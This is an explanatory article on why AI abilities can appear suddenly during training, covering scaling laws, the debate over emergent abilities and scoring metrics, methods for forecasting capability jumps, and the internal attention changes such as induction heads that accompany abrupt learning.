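# Why AI capabilities can appear suddenly in training, and why some development teams succeed where others do not

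## What is a training run, and what would make a gain in ability sudden?

Today's AI systems, including chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. During training, a computer feeds the network examples and corrects the numbers slightly after each batch. Developers find out what the trained network can do largely by testing it.

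Some AI abilities seem to appear all at once in training, after long stretches of little change. Some development teams also get results that other teams with similar ideas and apparently similar resources do not. Explanations range from computing power to luck. Judging these explanations requires knowing what happens in a training run and what "sudden" means.

### Inside one run

A training run is one continuous process of using data to adjust a network's parameters, or weights, from their starting values to those of the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these parameters as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers.

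Most leading companies publish little about their training runs, so a fully documented run makes the best example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of two language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model's run went as follows.

The parameters start at random values. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network processes them in sequences of 8,192. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens. The loss would be 0.69 if the network always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 11.5 if it always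 gave 100,000 possible tokens equal probability.

A procedure called backpropagation then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and the training program moves every parameter slightly in that direction. Each such update is called a gradient step. Each step for the larger Olmo model used 1,024 sequences, or about 8.4 million tokens, so training on 5.5 trillion tokens of text took about 656,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell on a schedule the team had chosen.

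The program periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints let a team restart after a crash, and they let researchers find out later when an ability appeared. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) does the latter with checkpoints of Olmo 3 from step 0 to step 1,413,814. That step count is consistent with the 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained with smaller batches.

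In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. Pretraining took most of the time, about 47 days for the larger model, including two short further stages on selected material and on long documents.

Reinforcement learning comes after the model has studied worked examples. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or a person scores them, and the gradient steps make high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning and the other finishing stages together took about 9 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole training run cost $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour.

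### Compute, and what a scaling law predicts

Days and dollars depend on the machines. A better measure of the size of a run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it used, written FLOP. A simple formula estimates it:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about four more. For the larger Olmo model, the estimate is 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, about a hundred times as much.

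The formula needs two adjustments. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active, and arrives at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Olmo's figure despite the large difference in total parameters. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token, because the model has to write the text before it can train on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass for writing and another for comparison with a reference model. Each pass takes two operations per parameter, which raises the total for each token from six operations per parameter to ten.

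Compute matters to the question of suddenness because loss falls in a regular pattern as compute increases. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, data and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as data and training time were not the limit.

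Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted over 400 runs with a formula that separates the sources of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the last is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. As N and D grow, both terms shrink smoothly towards zero, with no sudden drops.

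However, the formula predicts the average loss over all tokens, which can hide a large improvement on a few of them. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from below 1% (a loss of 5) to about 90% (a loss of 0.1). This lowers the average loss by about 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a total loss of about 2.3 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so nobody would notice the change on the loss curve.

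Scores on particular tasks often don't follow average loss in a predictable way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. Scores did so on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, they got worse with scale, reversed direction, scattered, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. The exact share deserves little weight because it comes from one set of models, and some tasks changed category in a second set. Commonsense question-answering, for example, followed a simple curve in only one of the two sets.

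Averaging the loss across tokens seems to be part of why accuracy on tasks is hard to forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a predictor with access to the losses on individual tokens was 44% better at forecasting accuracy on 66 tasks than standard formulas that use only the average loss.

Loss is still informative about ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that two models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, provided they trained on the same data. Developers can roughly predict the loss a larger run will reach, so they know the model will have a definite set of abilities at that loss, but they don't know which ones.

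### Four things that "sudden" can mean

A gain in ability is sudden if it is steep along some axis, but people use the word for different axes. They may mean that the ability appeared within a few steps of one training run. They may mean that small models lack it and large ones have it, which is the usual sense of "emergent ability". They may also be comparing a company's new release with its last one, or one team's model with its rivals' models on the same day.

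An invented example shows how far these claims can come apart. Suppose that a company's best model solves 40 crossword clues out of 100.

In one version of the story, the model solved 5 clues for the first nine-tenths of its training run, then rose to 40 within a few thousand steps. The company's two smaller models also jumped late in training, to 30 and 35. Those two were its previous releases, and rival models now score 38 and 41, so only someone who tested the checkpoints would see a jump.

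Now suppose the large model's score climbs evenly throughout the run, while smaller models stay at 5 however long they train. The company has published checkpoints of the large model every month as it improved, and rivals with models of that size have done the same, so the only jump in score is between the smaller models and the large one.

Alternatively, suppose scores rise evenly during each run and across a series of six model sizes, but the company and its rivals all release only the smallest and the largest. Customers everywhere would see scores jump from 5 clues to 40 overnight because no company released the sizes in between.

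Finally, the company's progress could be gradual within its training runs, across model sizes and between releases, while its rivals stay at 5 because they filtered crosswords out of their training text. The company would then be far ahead, with no jump in its own records.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others, though news reports and even research papers conflate them. For example, a gap between a company and its competitors does not imply that anything dramatic happened during training, and a dramatic change during training may have no noticeable effect on the products.

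A gradual gain can also look sudden when the measurements along any axis are too far apart. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* includes no Olmo 3 checkpoints between step 512,000 and step 1,024,000, a gap of more than a third of the main pretraining stage. An ability that grew slowly throughout that gap would be weak at one checkpoint and strong at the next. Model sizes are even more widely spaced, with no Olmo model between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

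A sudden gain can be predictable. If it arrives at the same step in every run, anyone who has seen the earlier runs will expect it. Gradual gains can also surprise people. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes forecasting contests that the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt organised. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated how language models would score on certain tests a year later, but the next year's forecasts came much closer. Forecasters could have made the first error even if scores rose smoothly, because they may have expected a slower rise. Surprises can also occur without further training. Bengio and colleagues note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

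A gain's importance is also separate from its suddenness. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task is hardly more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so a small final improvement may matter more than all the earlier ones. Conversely, three-digit addition is among the most cited examples of a jump between model sizes, but it has little practical importance because any pocket calculator can do it.

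### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

"Unsupervised" has two unrelated meanings, and one popular explanation of surprising gains, that somebody left a run unsupervised, mixes them up. In machine learning, unsupervised learning means learning without human labels. Kaplan and colleagues use the term this way for training on raw text, where the next word serves as the right answer and no person has to supply one. Many researchers now prefer "self-supervised" for this. In everyday use, an unsupervised run is one that nobody is watching, which is better called an unattended run.

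Practically all large language models go through self-supervised pretraining, so it cannot by itself distinguish a successful team from its rivals. The term "self-supervised" also does not imply that people leave the run unattended. The Olmo team restarted its run after crashes, made the software faster during training, and tested checkpoints before each new stage. Reinforcement learning, which depends on a score for each answer, could equally run over a weekend with nobody there.

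Watching a run does not change its parameters, either. A person affects a run only by stopping it, restarting it or changing its settings. If unattended runs ever do better, the most likely reason is that they continue past the point where an observer would have given up, and a team can also choose a longer run deliberately. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors and got a better model. In small networks, accuracy on new examples can rise sharply long after training seems finished, a phenomenon known as grokking.

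### The candidate explanations

Computing power is an obvious possible reason why some teams succeed where others do not. More of it may help by allowing a larger main run, or by leaving a surplus for experiments and repeats. But it cannot be the only factor. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites studies in which models trained with similar compute differed widely after their developers had finished refining them.

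Data is another possible cause, both how much a team has and how well the team selects it. Learning without labels is a related one, because it made such large amounts of text usable. Unusually long training runs, whether through neglect or by design, are also a possible cause.

Chance is harder to assess. Every run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that a team can typically afford to train a large model only once, so it rarely learns what another seed would have produced. The Olmo team did repeat one short stage of its larger model's training with the data in a different order, and averaged the two results. That decision is an example of the last candidate, the choices teams make about methods, settings and when to stop.

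## When does steady improvement look like a jump, and can the jump be forecast?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave "emergent ability" its usual meaning of an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. On a graph of test scores against model size, the scores stay at the level of random guessing up to some critical size and then climb well above it.

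One of their examples was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped with the version that had 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training. For LaMDA, a family of models from Google, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP. On three-digit addition alone, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

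Another example was Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model and Chinchilla both did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters and about eight times the training compute. PaLM beat chance, which showed that the design could work at a large enough scale.

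The thresholds on Wei and colleagues' list range from 40 million parameters, for adding eight-digit numbers with the working written out, to PaLM's 540 billion. Wei and colleagues did not consider these thresholds fixed, because better training data might give a smaller model the same ability. If abilities arrive without warning, a developer could train a larger model and only then discover that it has a dangerous skill.

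### How scoring can turn a slope into a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from the scaling laws for loss. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, then the probability p that a model gets a token right rises smoothly as well, because p = e^(−loss). Many tests, however, give credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer has k tokens and mistakes are independent of each other, then

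chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average mistakes in ten tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the third, the average number of mistakes falls from five to one, but the rate of perfect answers rises about 350-fold.

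Wide gaps between the model sizes tested can make the improvement look even more sudden. Suppose the loss on these tokens starts at 0.69 and halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. Five models, each ten times larger than the last, would then give perfect answers 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% of the time. Accuracy rises steeply but without a break, though someone who tested only the first and fourth models would see it jump from 0.1% to 42%.

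Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A test of 100 questions cannot record any success rate between zero and 1%. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on such a test about 90% of the time, the same score as a model that never succeeds.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked these claims on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They first rescored the same answers, replacing all-or-nothing accuracy with the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer. The jump became a steady improvement. They then went back to all-or-nothing accuracy but used many more questions, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^k implies, although mistakes are not really independent.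 Only four model sizes were publicly available, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so this is good evidence that the small models had some ability but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases came from two scoring rules, which give a point only if the output matches the target exactly or only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. That percentage would be weak evidence if nearly all the tests used those two rules. As a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined.

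Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The evidence supports a weaker claim, that harsh scoring and small tests can make steady improvement look like a jump, and did so in some of the famous cases.

### Thresholds that gentler scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps. Word in Context and several of their other examples require only a single choice, so there is no long answer in which small mistakes could compound. They also could not tell from the smoothly falling loss at what model size the score would start to rise.

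The Brier score can improve even when the model gets no better at the task. For questions with four options, it can be calculated by adding up the squared errors of the four probabilities, so lower is better. A model that picks an option at random and gives it all the probability averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. The second model is less overconfident, but it knows no more than the first. So a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't establish that an ability was growing all along.

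Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in models' loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, to make their losses comparable, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to climb. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar set in Chinese), GSM8K (school-level math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

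Models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve. Du and colleagues still found the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval when they measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

This result suggests that emergent abilities depend on a model's loss, and that size matters because larger models usually reach a lower loss. A small model can reach the same loss if it trains on enough text. Du and colleagues point to LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta that beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the curve has a bend rather than a jump. The bend is still hard to forecast, because earlier scores at the level of guessing don't indicate where it will come.

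The loss threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other models. Loss depends on the text and on how software splits it into tokens, so the threshold would change with a different training corpus.

Even where scoring explains a jump completely, the jump may still be what people care about because, as CSET pointed out, a model that almost succeeds is often of little use. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that all-or-nothing measures are the ones that matter for many purposes, in policy as well as in products. The formula p^k also applies to the steps of a long task. If a model gets each of ten necessary steps right half the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it almost never finishes. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes about a third of the time, which may be enough for some people to start relying on it.

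The measurement argument is therefore most valuable because it gives developers reason to hope they can forecast jumps. If a steadily improving quantity underlies a jump, a developer might be able to predict when the jump will come by measuring that quantity in small models.

### Extending the curve: OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The best-known attempt is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted small runs to indicate what the large one would do. It began with loss, measured on a body of the company's own computer code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

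L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Shortly after the main run started, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the final loss accurately.

The team also tried to predict a practical ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model passes a problem if its program works, so the scoring is all-or-nothing. OpenAI dealt with this by taking logarithms. If the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is p^10, then minus the logarithm of that chance is ten times the loss per token, and it should fall as smoothly as the loss does. OpenAI found approximately this pattern:

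average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The constants α and k come from the small models, and this k is unrelated to the number of tokens. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and, before training finished, recorded predictions based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one OpenAI shows in a graph. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

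OpenAI's prediction, made in advance across a thousandfold gap, is impressive, but it left out the 15 hardest problems because OpenAI could estimate a pass rate only where small models succeeded at least occasionally. A large model might solve the hardest problems even though every small one had failed, so the forecast did not cover the cases most like an emergent ability. OpenAI also did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check or repeat.

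OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Measuring very rare successes

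Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to measure success rates so low that ordinary tests record them as zero. Their method, PassUntil, has the model attempt a problem repeatedly, with some randomness, until it succeeds once or twice. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts per problem, enough to detect success rates of about 0.001%.

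They trained two series of models on different mixtures of text and code, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. From the usual scaling law for loss, they derived a law for the success rate:

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

N is again the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. If the law holds, a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is a straight line, which is easy to extend. Hu and colleagues fitted the law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Fitting each problem separately usually worked better than fitting the test's average score, because easy problems approach a perfect score while hard ones are still near zero. For the hardest problems, which had too few successes to fit, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

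Besides HumanEval, they used a task about working out dates and another about guessing a film from a row of emoji. These were the predictions from fitting problems separately, with the size of the error worked out from the scores:

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
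| Dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji films, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.05% is the best of the four. The gap was also short, since the target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the prediction and, because the team increased the training text in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute. Still, the result matters because the emoji task was a standard example of an emergent ability. The small models would score zero on an ordinary test, but enough attempts revealed success rates that rose along a predictable curve.

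Other tasks did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight that give the model examples of an unusual pattern and ask it to continue. On five of them, success rose increasingly faster than the law predicted as models grew, which the team calls accelerated emergence. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the small models' results would underestimate the large models. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the curve is missing points.

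Compounding steps do not explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a task follows the law, the whole task improves more slowly than the law predicts as models grow, because the easy steps have less room to improve and the hardest step increasingly determines the result. They suggest that a large model may contain more than one internal mechanism for a task, with a better one taking over at larger sizes. Curves based on this idea fit the data well, but Hu and colleagues describe their own test of it as superficial.

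PassUntil also does not work on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time, and these chance successes far outnumber the rare real ones.

### Fine-tuning a small model to reveal what is coming

Snell and colleagues addressed the case OpenAI had left out, in which every available model is still guessing. They used fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They measured how the threshold at which the ability appears shifted with the number of examples, then extrapolated to no fine-tuning, where the model sees only a few examples in its prompt.

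They described the score with a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They then modelled how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

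To test the method, Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a family of freely available models with checkpoints from throughout training. They fitted the formula only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had not acquired the abilities in any useful sense, and checked the forecast against the 7-billion and 13-billion models, which had. They used MMLU, GSM8K, a set of commonsense questions and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one.

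They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the forecast succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model with the ability. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for commonsense questions. Forecasts from models weaker than these missed the threshold by more than the allowed margin.

These gaps are small compared with the differences between models that companies train. GPT-3's versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters differ about thirteenfold in compute, so a forecast that extends only fourfold from the smaller version would not cover the larger one. OpenAI's forecast extended a thousandfold, but it was for problems that small models sometimes solved. Forecasts cover a much shorter range when every model is still guessing, as with Snell and colleagues' fourfold forecast.

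Snell and colleagues also made a forecast on a harder test, a set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three sizes, the team predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data. The team put the threshold only 0.15 units of loss beyond the largest model, but reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. An error of 0.1 units, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, could therefore mean a large error in the predicted number of parameters at that scale.

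Even at short range, the method could help a developer compare data sets without training a large model on each. The second version of OpenLLaMA differs from the first only in its training text, and the method correctly predicted that the second would improve on MMLU sooner. But Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change already under way inside the network, or it may bring out an ability that the model had but did not show. They also warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many different skills, such as the work of AI agents.

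### Why many forecasts fail

Multiple-choice tests are common in the field, and their results are among the hardest to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely different scores followed training compute.

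On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first took the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. On about 90% of questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring requires, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

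Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives the same two options 4% and 6%. The probability of the right option has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a developer also has to predict the probability of each wrong option, which the ordinary scaling laws for loss do not cover.

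This finding qualifies the "mirage" argument, which three of the same researchers had made a year earlier. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore the close relationship with compute, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A smoother score can therefore remove an apparent jump and still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think prediction could improve, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to move together as compute grows, and researchers might find scaling laws for the wrong options too. They also cite evidence that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks do. If so, it would be easier to forecast that the next model will be better overall than whether it will have a particular skill.

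The same difficulty probably contributes to the irregular results of Lourie and colleagues, who found simple trends on only 39% of tasks. They also point out that results can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text and other material, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to score better at a given loss. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed better, although the models and their scores had not changed. A loss threshold therefore applies only to the text used to measure it, and forecasts based on different texts may disagree.

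Some of the irregularity may come from poor measurement. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie and colleagues saw a trend in one group of models but not in another, whose losses covered too narrow a range to show it. They limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods could make more tasks predictable. Until then, a developer has to show that a trend holds for a given task and set-up before relying on it.

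Work published in 2026 has not settled whether abilities emerge suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the question as contested. *Small-Scale Experiments* reviews the evidence and concludes that choosing scores carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. Forecasting one loss from another has progressed further. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work from 2025 that predicts a model's loss on one data set from its loss on another, up to about twenty times the training compute. That is much further than Snell and colleagues reached, but ability must still be predicted from the loss.

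The full title of *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that emergence can be forecast in advance for individual seeds, with calibrated uncertainty ranges and a preregistered test. If that holds for large models, it would address a gap in earlier methods, most of which predict where an ability will appear for a family of models but not when it will appear in a particular run.

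Later training makes forecasting harder. The forecasts by Hu and colleagues and by Snell and colleagues are for models that have only been pretrained. A released model has usually also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that the uncertainties of each stage compound. A developer could predict the pretraining loss exactly and still misjudge the finished model.

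## What changes inside a network when an ability appears abruptly?

Researchers can investigate what changed inside a network by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after a sudden gain, because scores and losses only show when its behaviour changed. In several of the cases they have examined most closely, the main change was in attention, the part of the network that controls how much each word in a text influences a prediction. These are cases of abrupt learning, in which performance on the training task itself improves sharply after a long plateau.

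### How two attention heads complete a repeated sequence

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list through a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. For each token, a head scores that token and all the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern. Early in training, they are often nearly equal, so each token receives roughly an average of the information from itself and all earlier tokens.

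Suppose a story mentions "Marta Quill", with each name a single token, and later the word "Marta" appears again. A model that can continue repeated sequences will predict "Quill". Two heads in different layers can produce this prediction together:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one. At "Quill", it adds a record that the preceding token was "Marta".
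2. A copying head, in the later layer, starts from the second "Marta" and puts its weight on any token with a record of "Marta". That token is "Quill", so the head raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

Researchers call the copying head an induction head. The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

Neither head can complete the sequence alone. A head's score depends only on the information stored at the two tokens it compares. Without the record of the preceding token, nothing at "Quill" shows that it followed "Marta". The copying head could still find the first "Marta", but it would copy that token and predict "Marta" again. Without the copying head, the records exist but nothing uses them to find the earlier sequence.

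This dependence can make learning slow at first and fast later. Suppose each head has a strength between 0 and 1, and the benefit to the model is the product of the two strengths. When both are at 0.01, raising one by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the benefit. When both are at 0.5, the same change adds 0.005, fifty times as much. Each gradient step strengthens a component according to how much that would lower the loss at that moment, so each head strengthens slowly until the other is partly in place.

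### Early evidence from language models

Olsson, Elhage and their colleagues at Anthropic looked for this change in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 while the models processed roughly their 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times the probability with the longer context.

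Induction heads formed in the same window, which covered only 1% or 2% of training for the large models. Most new skills don't visibly change the average loss, but this one made a bump in it. Models with a single layer showed no bump, formed no induction heads and improved little with longer context, as expected if the ability needs two heads in sequence.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the network's design so that a head could combine information about each token with information about the one before it, which normally requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, single-layer models learned to use longer context, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In small models, removing the induction heads after training greatly reduced the benefit of context.

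The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and except in experiments with a different data set, all the models saw the same text in the same order. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they did find heads that copied random sequences and also helped to translate between languages. This suggests the mechanism can do more than repeat names, but a few examples are not enough to establish how much of a large model's ability depends on it.

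The new heads also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the transition, the model was worse at predicting "Potter" there, because copying favoured "Dursley".

The cause of the transition remained unclear. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that relatively little was still known about how induction heads emerge and differ from one another.

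A year earlier, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*) had found a similar transition in how BERT learns grammar. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. When "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, the model can predict it better by attending to "builds" and "ugly", the words grammatically connected to it.

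In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Attention heads that focused on grammatical neighbours appeared abruptly at the start of this drop. The model's score on BLiMP, a test in which the model must pick the grammatical one of two similar sentences, rose sharply soon afterwards. The jumps remained with continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

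To test whether the attention patterns caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss whenever a head attended to grammatical neighbours. When the penalty applied throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, these models averaged 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary models. Guessing would give 50%, so the patterns matter for grammar but are not the only way to get sentences right. Among finished ordinary models, those with stronger grammatical attention did not score better than those with weaker attention.

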